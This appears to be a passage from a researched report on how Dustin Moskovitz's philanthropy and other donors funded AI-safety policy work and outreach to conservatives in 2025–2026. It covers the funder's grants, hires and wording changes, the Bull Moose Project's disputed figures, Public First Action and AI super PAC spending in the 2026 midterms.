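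The Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative advocacy group, tried to quantify this in *The $43 Billion Machine*, which its *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026) dates to late April 2026. The summary of *The $43 Billion Machine* puts Moskovitz at the center of a network that also includes Anthropic's founders, staff and investors, the technology billionaires Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its main figures measure quite different things.

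| Figure | What it covers | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| $5.9 billion | Money the whole network has already given | About two-thirds appears to be Coefficient Giving's grants, for all its causes |
| $37.8 billion | Public pledges, mainly by Anthropic's founders | Most of the recipients are still unknown |
| $611 million | The whole network's political gifts | Moskovitz supplied only 22% |
| $135 million | Political gifts linked to Moskovitz | The summary attributes them to Coefficient Giving |
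| 99.8% | Democrats' share of political gifts | The press release applies it to a different group |

The $135 million figure is plausible for Moskovitz. His 2016 pledge and 2024 gifts total $71 million, and he was also a major donor in 2020. But it is a mistake to attribute his personal giving to the charitable organization.

The press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, went further than the summary. In it, Aiden Buzzetti, the organization's president, wrote that groups backed by Anthropic had spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". But the $5.9 billion seems to include the $611 million of political gifts, which would be only about a tenth of it. The rest includes Coefficient Giving's grants for global health and scientific research. Buzzetti also applied the 99.8% to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees, whereas the summary applied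 it to a total that includes Moskovitz and the other megadonors. The same percentage is unlikely to be correct for both.

The total depends heavily on which donors are counted. A Washington Examiner headline from September 2025 put gifts to Democrats by "Anthropic backers" at $174 million, less than a third of the Bull Moose figure from seven months later. Adding Hoffman and Bankman-Fried makes the network look richer and more partisan, but it does not show how Coefficient Giving chose among think tanks.

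Moskovitz controls his political gifts and, to some extent, his foundation's grants. A conservative could fairly doubt that he would fund work likely to hurt Democrats, and his limit on right-of-center grants gives that doubt some support. But to show that the political gifts and the grants were one system, Bull Moose would have needed examples of grants that served Democratic campaigns, or of good proposals that lost funding because they would help Republicans.

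Some of its other evidence counts against the view that the funding was Democratic. The summary criticizes the network for promoting bills like California's SB 53 in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee. Republicans dominate the government in all five states, so these bills would need their votes.

The report's treatment of Republican staff has a similar problem. Buzzetti claimed that the groups had blocked the hiring of Republicans. But in a passage quoted by the Washington Examiner, the report accuses the movement of retaining half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms and of hiring "enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship". By this reasoning, a group is guilty of bias or of covering it up whether or not it hires Republicans. A fairer test would be whether the Republicans could change what a group did.

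Humans First, a conservative campaign for AI regulation, faced the same suspicion. It grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, which had received early funding from Open Philanthropy, and some Trump allies wondered whether it was a front. Amy Kremer, the Trump ally who took it over, said that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz and that he hadn't funded the center for several years. Open Philanthropy made its exit grant to the center in October 2023, which is consistent with her second claim.

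Bull Moose also has political ties. Pixel Envy's blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* notes that Bull Moose shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. The post also places Bull Moose on OpenAI's side of a fight with Anthropic over who writes the rules. That seems too simple, since Bull Moose has also endorsed new rules for app stores and an antitrust bill aimed at large technology companies. The ties are a reason to check the arithmetic, which has significant problems regardless of them.

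### From a party to a company

By 2026 many of the attacks were as much about Anthropic as about the Democrats. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump accused AI safety groups of promoting regulation that would favor Anthropic. Coefficient Giving declined to comment. In September, the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a similar charge about organizations that warn of AI's harms.

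This suspicion stems from close personal ties. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Alexander Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and admitted that the effective altruism label now "has a lot of baggage".

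Because Anthropic is in open conflict with the Trump administration, these ties give Republicans who distrust the company another reason to distrust its investors' philanthropy. But not all former grantees defend Anthropic. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which Bull Moose had listed among the network's front groups, signed a public statement against the company. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses it of a "reckless attempt to build recursively self-improving AI". The center had not received Open Philanthropy's support for some time, so its independence may not be typical of groups that still depend on the money.

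## What did the funder change after the 2025 turn to deregulation?

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy. Agencies had to identify anything they had done under Biden's order that conflicted with this aim, then suspend, revise or rescind it. White House advisers had 180 days to write a plan.

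The Trump administration released the AI Action Plan on 23 July. Trump signed three more orders that day, on "woke AI" in government, faster permits for data centers and exports of American AI, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *Trump Administration Issues AI Action Plan and Series of AI Executive Orders* (2025). The plan called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". But it recommended that the government test the most advanced models for national security risks and support research on how to understand and control AI systems, both goals the funder shared.

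On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which the Senate had refused to block that summer. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and put some states' broadband money at risk. It also called for preemption, a federal law that would override state ones, except on matters such as child safety. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the laws stayed in force unless a court or Congress acted.

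Over the same period the funder changed some of its wording, its staff and its rules about money.

| Date | Change | Kind | Reason the funder gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | Good Ventures will consider more right-of-center AI policy proposals | Money | None |
| 15 October 2025 | The AI program becomes Navigating Transformative AI | Wording | People wrongly thought it opposed technology |
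| October 2025 | Job notice seeks policy advisers from a range of political backgrounds | Staff | Expansion of US policy work |
| 25 January 2026 | The open call for AI governance proposals closes | Money | Staff should spend more time finding gaps themselves |
| 9 July 2026 | Caleb Watney takes over US AI policy | Staff | Watney's policy experience, and relief for Muehlhauser |
| July 2026 | Job notice names cross-partisan coalitions as a goal | Wording | Support should last when power changes hands |

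The two job notices come closest to a political explanation, and neither mentions the Trump administration.

### Good Ventures reconsiders the right

On 1 October 2025, Alexander Berger reported that Good Ventures was open to "a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy". In 2024, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, had written that the foundation did not want to fund some kinds of advocacy on the right. Berger said it would now judge such proposals case by case, and he hoped to share clearer limits over time.

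Berger didn't say why. A natural guess is that Republicans now ran the federal government and the funder had too few partners among them, but that may be only part of the reason, or none of it, because the donors seem to have relaxed several restrictions at once. In the same comment, he also reopened two areas with no obvious connection to Republicans: research on whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, and some work on long-run strategy.

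Berger also wrote that "we don't think any of this is a huge update", because the organization was working more with other donors. The earlier invented example of a conservative founder seeking $1 million illustrates when that would be true. Suppose again that each outside donor has a 40% chance of paying, and that Good Ventures, which would once have refused, now has a 30% chance. The founder's chance of getting the money rises from 40% to 58% with one interested outside donor, but only from 78% to 85% with three. The reopening therefore matters most to founders with few other potential donors, who are likely to be newcomers.

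Newcomers were also the least likely to hear about the change. Berger announced it in a comment under the announcement of the June 2024 cuts, more than fifteen months after that post was published. Twelve days later, another reader reposted the comment because they thought some people had missed it. A Republican congressional aide with an idea for an AI think tank would probably have missed it. If Habryka was right that founders respond to what they expect from funders, a little-publicized policy change won't produce many new conservative proposals.

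Case-by-case review also makes it harder for founders to plan. They can plan around a published rule, even a restrictive one, but under the new policy neither they nor Coefficient Giving's staff can be sure in advance what the donors will accept. Each review takes up some of the donors' attention, which the donors described in 2024 as scarcer than their money. Staff might reasonably save that attention for the conservative proposals they like best.

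### A new name for the AI program

Two weeks later Open Philanthropy renamed its AI program, formerly called Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) explains that the focus on risk had led some people to think the organization opposed AI, or technological progress in general. Staff said they were "strongly pro-technology" and pointed to their funding for scientific research. They also preferred a shorter name that stated what they were for.

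That explanation doesn't refer to any party. But the misconception was most damaging among the people then in power, as Sacks showed when he attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex" a month later. I suspect staff had critics like him at least partly in mind, although people on the left and in the technology industry could easily have shared the misconception.

Little changed besides the name. The vast majority of the grants would still go to reducing catastrophic risk, and staff said they were not leaving any grantmaking areas and would judge proposals as before. The main addition was an interest in work to help people realize AI's largest benefits, which staff described as a young area of research. The conservative objection that the program's grantees wanted new rules would still have applied on 16 October.

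The organization was already enthusiastic about technology and had funded it. In March 2025, seven weeks after Trump's inauguration, it committed at least $120 million over three years to economic growth and scientific progress. In Coefficient Giving's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025), staff blamed the growth of "(even well-intentioned) governmental regulation" for creating scarcity and raising costs. Many Republicans would agree with that, but so would the center-left supporters of the "abundance" movement. The fund's stated aims were faster growth and a lower cost of living, so it is weak evidence that the organization was responding to the new administration.

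Conservative reporters kept writing about the funder's older record. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reported that Jason Matheny, while working in the Biden White House, had hired Ben Buchanan from CSET. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown University continued to pay Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university under a law that lets agencies borrow experts. Buchanan then helped design the limits on chip exports to China. Republican Senator Ted Cruz had complained about this kind of hiring in 2024 letters that named Moskovitz.

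Buchanan replied that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The article includes the caveat that donors often support people who already agree with them. But the complaint was about where people had worked in 2021, which a new name or statement of principles could not change.

In 2025 Moskovitz responded to part of the criticism by moving his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity. He did this to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The transfer did not address his gifts to Democrats.

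### The end of the open call

When staff announced the program's new name in October, they said existing calls for proposals would "remain open and unchanged". The AI governance call closed a little over three months later. Coefficient Giving expected its giving in this area to keep growing in 2026, but wanted staff to spend more time finding and filling important gaps. It will probably open more calls but hasn't decided when.

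This explanation has no hint of politics, and it fits what the organization was saying elsewhere. In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 annual letter, Berger wrote that many of its best grants had become possible only after staff recruited a founder or effectively incubated an organization. He acknowledged that this takes far more staff time per dollar at first, so AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, but he didn't discuss party balance.

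The closure may still have been harder on conservative groups than on others. An established grantee can call the person who handled its last grant, but a conservative group without contacts in AI safety had more need of a public form. Applicants could also allow staff to share their proposals with other funders, so one application could reach donors without Good Ventures' reservations about the right.

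Recruiting founders could be a better answer to the shortage of good conservative proposals that Muehlhauser described. Staff can look for a capable conservative and help that person start something. Open Philanthropy did this on a small scale in criminal justice when it asked Pat Nolan for a proposal, but Nolan was already well known on the right. A new group started because Coefficient Giving wanted it would have trouble proving its independence. Even Humans First, which had a much weaker link to the funder, had to deny being a front.

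Berger warned in the letter against a related mistake, where funders think they have all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors". He was concerned that funders would ignore what grantees know about their own field. A conservative group that takes its strategy from a funder known for its liberal donors is also unlikely to persuade other conservatives.

### Whom the organization hired

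The first hires with long experience of Washington came in the spring of 2025, before any of the changes in the table. Michael Brownlie joined in March to run government relations after two decades working in Congress. Brownlie's last job there was chief of staff to Senator Kyrsten Sinema, who had left the Democratic Party to become an independent. Coefficient Giving's *Michael Brownlie* says that office helped pass several bipartisan laws, including the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chip factories. A month later Melanie Harris became a senior policy adviser. Coefficient Giving's *Melanie Harris* lists earlier jobs at the White House budget office, the Defense Department and the House Armed Services Committee, but doesn't specify which party, if any, Harris worked for.

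In October 2025 the eleven-person AI governance team advertised for one or two more advisers "from a range of political and professional backgrounds". In *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy*, Coefficient Giving asked for applicants committed to bipartisan approaches and able to work with "ideologically diverse partners". Staff expected their priorities to change along with "the political landscape".

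The notice is also the best evidence of what the team wanted from Washington at that point. The initial goals it listed were to make the capabilities of advanced AI systems more transparent, set security standards for them, test them for national security risks and help institutions prepare for security threats. Testing for national security risks is also in Trump's Action Plan. Licensing, which several grantees had promoted in 2023, is not on the list. The team may have changed its mind about policy, or it may have chosen goals that made sense while Republicans controlled the government.

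Two senior policy advisers for US AI policy arrived the following spring and probably filled these posts. Zachary Atran came in March 2026 from the office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. Coefficient Giving's *Zachary Atran* mentions his work on a House Democratic commission on AI and on the bipartisan House AI task force. Lieu led that task force with Jay Obernolte, the Republican who later co-wrote the draft federal AI bill, so Atran may well know some of the Republicans who matter most on AI policy. Pavan Chima joined in April. According to Coefficient Giving's *Pavan Chima*, he had worked on AI policy at Amazon and spent more than a decade as a British diplomat.

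Samantha Wright joined in June to lead grants for communications about AI governance. Coefficient Giving's *Samantha Wright* describes a career in film campaigns and then in funding climate communications. This experience is relevant, but most contacts in climate philanthropy are on the left.

None of these five biographies mentions a job with a Republican politician. Five people are a small part of an organization that planned to hire about 70 in 2026, and others may have such experience. Republicans who understood technology policy were also hard to recruit then, because the administration was hiring them too. Still, the organization had asked for political range in its advisers. Of the two people who seem to have filled those posts, one came from a Democrat's office and the other had spent most of their career outside American politics.

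### Watney and the new US policy team

Watney's appointment in July 2026 changed more than any of these hires, because it put one person in charge of US AI policy, the Abundance & Growth Fund and government relations. Coefficient Giving cited Watney's policy entrepreneurship, knowledge of the policy landscape and eye for talent, and said that Muehlhauser had helped recruit Watney in order to hand over the US work. Muehlhauser's team became AI Governance & International Policy. Coefficient Giving didn't describe Watney as a link to the right in the announcement. Watney's closest comment on the subject was that building good institutions takes "a rare balance of ambition and pluralism".

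Watney knows the free-market part of the right, which is usually the most skeptical of regulation. His time at R Street and Mercatus should help him judge a conservative proposal on its merits and find people who might write one. But he later ran innovation policy at the Progressive Policy Institute, and at the Institute for Progress he managed work on high-skilled immigration, which many of Trump's supporters want to restrict. The conservatives most willing to regulate AI companies, such as Steve Bannon, belong instead to the populist part of the right.

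Putting AI policy and the growth fund under the same manager could help with that part. Someone who campaigns against needless permits and zoning rules is more believable when asking for a few rules on the most dangerous AI systems. Berger and Oehlsen had taken much the same position on regulation, but the two kinds of work now share a budget holder and a government relations team.

The wording changed most clearly in the notice for Watney's new team, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*. In it, Coefficient Giving lists "supporting durable cross-partisan coalitions" among the team's goals and seeks people who can help build support that "survives changes in power". This states the argument about lasting laws more directly than the organization's earlier documents did. "Cross-partisan" also implies that some grantees belong to the right, which "bipartisan" did not.

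The wording's effect on the grants will depend on who is hired. The notice listed three strengths for grantmakers, coalition-building, technical knowledge and policy entrepreneurship, and candidates needed depth in only one. It also dropped the earlier request for a range of political backgrounds. The team could end up with a former Republican staffer who knows which conservative groups have influence, or with several people who value such coalitions but have never worked in one. Applications closed on 2 August 2026, so new hires would have had little time to make grants by December.

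### Grants to the right since the reopening

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is the obvious place to look for new money, since it was the only clearly right-of-center AI policy group with a grant before October 2025. FAI's *About* page lists Coefficient Giving, the name Open Philanthropy adopted in November 2025, among its major supporters. The entry could reflect a new grant or an updated name for an old supporter, and the list has no dates or amounts to show which. FAI's two earlier awards, including the $423,500 that Open Philanthropy called an exit grant, are enough to explain the entry.

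A new grant might also have reached FAI under another name. The same list includes the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which sometimes pays grants that Coefficient Giving recommends, and FAI also thanks anonymous individual donors.

None of the announcements and job notices described above names a right-of-center AI policy group as a new grantee. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because individual awards normally appear in the grants database, often months late, and some never appear. Good Ventures changed what it was willing to consider, but it is still unclear how much more money has gone to right-of-center groups as a result.

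A modest amount of money would be enough to change the funder's record on conservative groups. In the October 2025 notice, staff expected each new adviser who made grants to direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year. If an adviser directed $20 million and gave 5% of it to conservative groups, they would receive $1 million, slightly more than the $976,000 FAI received from its two awards.

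Small grants also become less significant as the budget grows. New grantmakers on Watney's team will each have tens of millions of dollars a year. When Coefficient Giving advertised jobs across its catastrophic risk teams in spring 2026, it said that many grantmakers on those teams directed more than $50 million in their first year. If US AI policy grants reached $100 million a year, another half a million dollars for FAI would be 0.5% of the total. A renewal at the old level would show that Good Ventures had dropped its objection, but it would hardly make the funding cross-partisan.

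Even a large grant to FAI would have a limited effect on the institution's position, because FAI generally takes no positions and lets its staff disagree in public. The money could pay for conservative analysts who argue for AI safeguards, but their colleagues would remain free to argue the opposite.

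## Who else paid to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives?

The main named funders of recent outreach to conservatives are Anthropic, some of its employees, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The largest effort, a $15 million project from the advocacy group Public First Action, was more than 15 times the size of FAI's two Open Philanthropy grants combined. There is no public evidence that Dustin Moskovitz, Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving paid for any of this outreach, but much of the money came from anonymous donors, so outsiders can't rule out that they did.

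### Public First Action

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First Action in November 2025. It is a 501(c)(4), so it doesn't have to name its donors. Three super PACs operate alongside it: Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; and Public First, which works with both. Stewart leads Defending Our Values and Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

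Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on 17 July, in *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*, that the group wanted to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives. According to the Washington Examiner, the campaign opened with more than $7 million of advertising featuring Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, all Republicans who had already backed guardrails. Open Philanthropy's grants to FAI had paid for policy research and advocacy, whereas this money rewards politicians in front of their own voters for that position.

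It was a lot of money by the standards of conservative AI policy. The America First Policy Institute (2025), a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, announced a three-year, $10 million AI program and called it the conservative movement's most significant investment in the subject.

The funding source for the $15 million project is not public. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, because four days after the announcement it gave Public First Action a second $20 million, bringing its total to $40 million. Anthropic (2026) says both gifts were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". An advertisement that praises a senator's position on AI without asking for votes may well count as education, so those terms don't rule out Anthropic as the funder.

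Most of Public First Action's money came from donors other than Anthropic, which Citation Needed calls the network's chief funder. By 30 June the group had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). With the July gift, Anthropic's share comes to 40% at most, though it could still be the largest single donor.

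Some of the other donors are known because super PACs must disclose their donors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Public First super PAC $1 million in May, and five other Anthropic employees together gave more than $2 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). A Google DeepMind employee added $250,000. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, had earlier given $500,000. These gifts total a few million dollars, so the donors of most of the other $60 million are not publicly known.

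Some of that anonymous money went into elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated in spring 2026 that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Because of Anthropic's restrictions, the money had to come from other donors, none of whom had disclosed their identity. The restrictions matter less than they seem to, because if Anthropic pays for staff and education, other donors' money becomes available for campaigns.

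### Family groups and the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute instead funded organizations that social conservatives already trusted. It gave $550,000 to the Institute for Family Studies, which works on marriage, parenting and child well-being, for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI". According to the grant page, Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026), the project aims to guide AI development to protect human and family interests. The grant was almost the same size as FAI's first grant from Open Philanthropy.

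The award was part of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 program. The institute's *2025 Grants* also lists Organized Intelligence, a faith-informed project in Utah on the ethical and spiritual questions that AI raises. In January 2026 the institute brought about 90 people to a New Orleans hotel for a secret meeting, without telling them who else was coming. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reports that they included church leaders, conservative academics, MAGA commentators, union representatives and progressive organizers. The meeting led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a short list of guidelines, in March.

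Conservatives like these have their own reasons to want limits on AI, much as Pat Nolan had his own reasons to want fewer people in prison. Their existence is some evidence against Muehlhauser's view that good right-of-center proposals were scarce. But his team judged proposals by their effect on catastrophic risk, and a group that wants to keep chatbots away from children may have little interest in testing models for dangerous capabilities.

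Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, is a major funder of AI safety. The institute's page for the family project doesn't list the donors who funded the grant, so it is unclear whether any of Tallinn's money reached conservatives this way.

The Institute for Family Studies then joined a larger coalition, the Alliance for a Better Future, along with the American Principles Project, the Heritage Foundation and several others. The alliance launched in March 2026 with plans to spend at least $10 million that year on lobbying and advertising, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative think tank, chairs its policy council. The alliance's polling found that 81% of voters supported government guardrails to protect consumers and children, according to The Daily Signal's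 *Pro-Family Tech Coalition Launches to Protect Kids From AI Threats* (2026).

Sources disagree about which side this alliance is on. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) calls it a pro-AI group allied with Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC. According to the launch coverage, it campaigns against technology companies' efforts to remove state protections, and The Daily Signal uses Leading the Future as its example of those efforts. The launch coverage is closer to the group's own account and fits its membership better, but Gage may have had a reason that the guide doesn't give. Knowing who the alliance's donors are would help settle the matter, but they do not appear to be public. The American Principles Project's membership in the alliance also doesn't show who pays for the project's own work on AI.

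The Alliance for Secure AI is a separate organization. Its founder, Brendan Steinhauser, was an early organizer in the Tea Party, the conservative movement that opposed President Obama's spending and health law. According to the encyclopedia entry *Alliance for Secure AI*, the group opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws in July 2025 and Trump's executive order that December, and later launched a website that tracks job losses linked to AI. Steinhauser's background helps explain why conservatives might listen to the group, but it doesn't show who funds it.

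### Tom Brown's turn to the Republicans

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, has become the company's main contact with the Trump White House. His early political gifts were small and went to Democrats or the left. *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) reports $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016, $250 to a Democratic candidate in Virginia in 2021, and $2,900 in 2022 to Carrick Flynn, a Democrat backed by wealthy effective altruists.

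Michelle Valentine, an entrepreneur married to Brown, began giving to Republicans in April 2026 and made more than half a dozen donations that month at the legal maximum of $3,500 per candidate for each election. Shultz describes Brown as a new donor to Republican causes too. Shultz also cites Wall Street Journal reporting that the couple had bought a house in Washington and privately called themselves allies of the Republican Party.

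Shultz suspects a "conveniently timed rebrand", and the dates support that. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in late February, and Anthropic sued in March. Valentine's donations started in April, when Amodei was also meeting senior White House officials. Gifts like these could get the company a hearing without persuading any conservatives that AI needs safeguards. They are better evidence of Anthropic's need for Republican allies than of a plan to build support for AI policy on the right.

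### What the super PACs spent in 2026

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the midterms by 6 November, according to Gage, who used Transformer's tracker. Industry-backed groups spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that want more regulation, including Public First's network, spent the other $44.4 million.

The figures cover independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign. Other totals use wider definitions. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, put spending by Leading the Future and its affiliates at $28.4 million in mid-October, already above Gage's later figure for the whole industry side. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported $48 million from safety groups and individuals, including individuals' direct donations.

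The $72.3 million total could rise, because super PACs had to file another report by 3 December. MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, spent $471 million according to the December filings cited in Raw Story's *Trump's political money machine is running on fumes* (2026), so AI money was a modest part of the election by comparison.

Only some of the $44.4 million was meant to win over Republicans. Jobs and Democracy spent millions on Alex Bores's losing primary campaign, and Public First gave $3 million in October to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener. Two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, mostly attacked Republicans. Gage credits them with defeating all 11 of their targets, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both lists, so they had ten targets, nine of them Republicans. A conservative who saw these groups as one movement could reasonably doubt that it was seeking conservative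 support.

Most of the Republicans whom Public First's network supported lost. Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer lost in Texas, as did Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida, while Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. The network's Democrats did much better. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First nevertheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

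Republican candidates did badly that year regardless of their views on AI. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Republicans backed by Leading the Future also lost the group's three most competitive races, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina. In Florida's 25th district, the industry network backed the winning Democrat, while Public First's backed the losing Republican. Results like these can't separate the effect of a candidate's position on AI from the effect of party.

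The industry side had also become less consistent. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash. Leading the Future spent $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Evidently, a Republican could back safeguards and still get help from the industry.

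### Did Moskovitz or his organizations pay for any of this?

When Public First launched, The New York Times named Moskovitz among the people who seemed to be involved. A representative told Gizmodo (*The Latest Thing AI Is Accelerating Is How Much U.S. Elections Suck*) that neither Moskovitz nor his philanthropic organizations were funding it. The denial dates from November 2025, before the group had raised most of its money.

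| Group | Active on AI since | Main audience | Named donors | Moskovitz, Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | November 2025 | Both parties, with $15 million for conservatives | Anthropic, $40 million | Denied at launch; most later donors undisclosed |
| Public First super PAC | November 2025 | Both parties | Amodei, $1 million; five other Anthropic staff, over $2 million; Cohen and others | Not among the donors reported |
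| Institute for Family Studies | 2025 | Social conservatives | Future of Life Institute, $550,000 | No direct grant known |
| Alliance for a Better Future | March 2026 | Parents and social conservatives | None known | Unknown |
| American Principles Project | By March 2026 | Social conservatives | None known | Unknown |
| Alliance for Secure AI | By July 2025 | General public, with a conservative founder | None known | Unknown |
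| Humans First | 2026 | Trump supporters | None known | Its leader says Moskovitz gave nothing |

Open Philanthropy has two indirect links to this funding. One is that it gave the Future of Life Institute at least $626,000 in general support between 2017 and 2020. The Future of Life Institute made its grant to the Institute for Family Studies years later, so Open Philanthropy deserves very little of the credit for it.

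The link through Brad Carson is closer. Open Philanthropy made a two-year grant in 2024 to ARI, which Carson led, and the grant was probably still running when he co-founded Public First Action. Open Philanthropy therefore helped sustain Carson's organization before this campaign existed, which isn't the same as paying for the campaign. Public First Action is not a Moskovitz project, but it is not wholly independent of Open Philanthropy's network either.

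In an article about election spending, Curi writes that Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety groups for years, but doesn't say that Coefficient Giving gave to the super PACs.

### A gap in the funding, or a division of labor?

Other donors may have had to fill a gap that Good Ventures left. The Future of Life Institute's family grant fits this reading fairly well, since it dates from 2025 and Good Ventures' limit was still in place for most of that year.

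The other reading is that donors sensibly divided the work so that conservative groups could avoid being linked to a controversial name. In September 2026, Fox News introduced Moskovitz as a Democratic megadonor in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026). A family-values group with a Good Ventures grant could expect similar coverage. Berger and Givens argued in 2025 that right-of-center groups benefit from right-of-center funders.

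The known replacement funders are hardly right-of-center, which weakens this second reading. Anthropic first gave to Public First Action in February 2026, the month the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. The company also has a commercial interest in the rules. Citation Needed notes that critics suspect the policies Anthropic promotes would benefit it, and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists it with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz's founders among the industry donors who had given over $180 million. A conservative group that took Anthropic's money to avoid being associated with Moskovitz would have gained little. Anonymous giving solves the problem better, as long as the donor list doesn't leak.

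Neither reading explains the election money very well. Public First Action started the month after Good Ventures reopened to more proposals from the right, and its donors cited a different motive. Cohen told Transformer that Leading the Future's spending prompted the $500,000 gift. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's effective altruism community who gave to candidates in both parties, told Curi much the same. As a charitable foundation, Good Ventures couldn't have supplied this money, though Moskovitz could have given it personally.

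The most useful evidence about the policy groups would be whom they asked for money and when. If the Institute for Family Studies approached Open Philanthropy before October 2025 and heard that Good Ventures wouldn't fund it, that would support the first reading. If it declined an offer, that would support the second. A group that never asked is harder to interpret, since it may have disliked the donor or assumed the answer would be no, as Habryka thought many founders did.

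The October 2025 change to Good Ventures' rules offers a cleaner test of why groups had stayed away, because its reputation on the right did not change. Only groups that had stayed away because of the rules, rather than the name, should have started applying once they heard about the change. It would also help to know whether Coefficient Giving's staff introduced any of these groups to the donors who eventually funded them. If they did, the division of labor was at least partly deliberate, and Coefficient Giving deserves some credit for grants that are not in its database.

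## Did funding across party lines keep influence in Washington?

Open Philanthropy's grantees kept some influence in Washington after January 2025, but little evidence suggests that funding across party lines was the reason. Their best-documented success came in July 2025, when the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws. One grantee helped, but conservatives who do not appear in the funder's published AI grants did more to turn Republican senators against the ban. The White House's move toward safety commitments in September 2026 seems to have resulted more from AI security failures than from the work of any think tank.

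Outsiders can look for four signs of influence: officials consult a group, its people get government jobs, the government adopts its proposals, and institutions or laws it supported survive. Each sign is stronger evidence if the grant came first, if a record shows what the grantee did, and if things would probably have gone differently without it. The last is the hardest to show, because a group that recommends a popular policy looks influential whenever the government adopts it.

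| Sign | Biden years | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to officials | RAND's Jeff Alstott shared a licensing plan with about 40 congressional staff of both parties | ARI and an FAI writer sent the administration ideas for its AI Action Plan |
| People in government | Ben Buchanan went from CSET to the White House; Horizon fellows worked for senators of both parties | Horizon still recruits for Congress and the executive branch |
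| Proposals adopted | RAND helped shape Biden's executive order on AI | The Action Plan has several ideas that ARI had proposed |
| Institutions and laws | The federal AI Safety Institute opened in 2023 | The institute survives in a weaker form; state AI laws survive |

Because FAI was the only clearly right-of-center grantee before October 2025, these cases mostly test how well nonpartisan and bipartisan groups coped with a Republican government. They can't show what a larger set of conservative grantees would have achieved.

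### Access and jobs

Some people connected to the grantees worked in the Biden White House. The clearest records of access under Trump are written submissions, which any organization could send.

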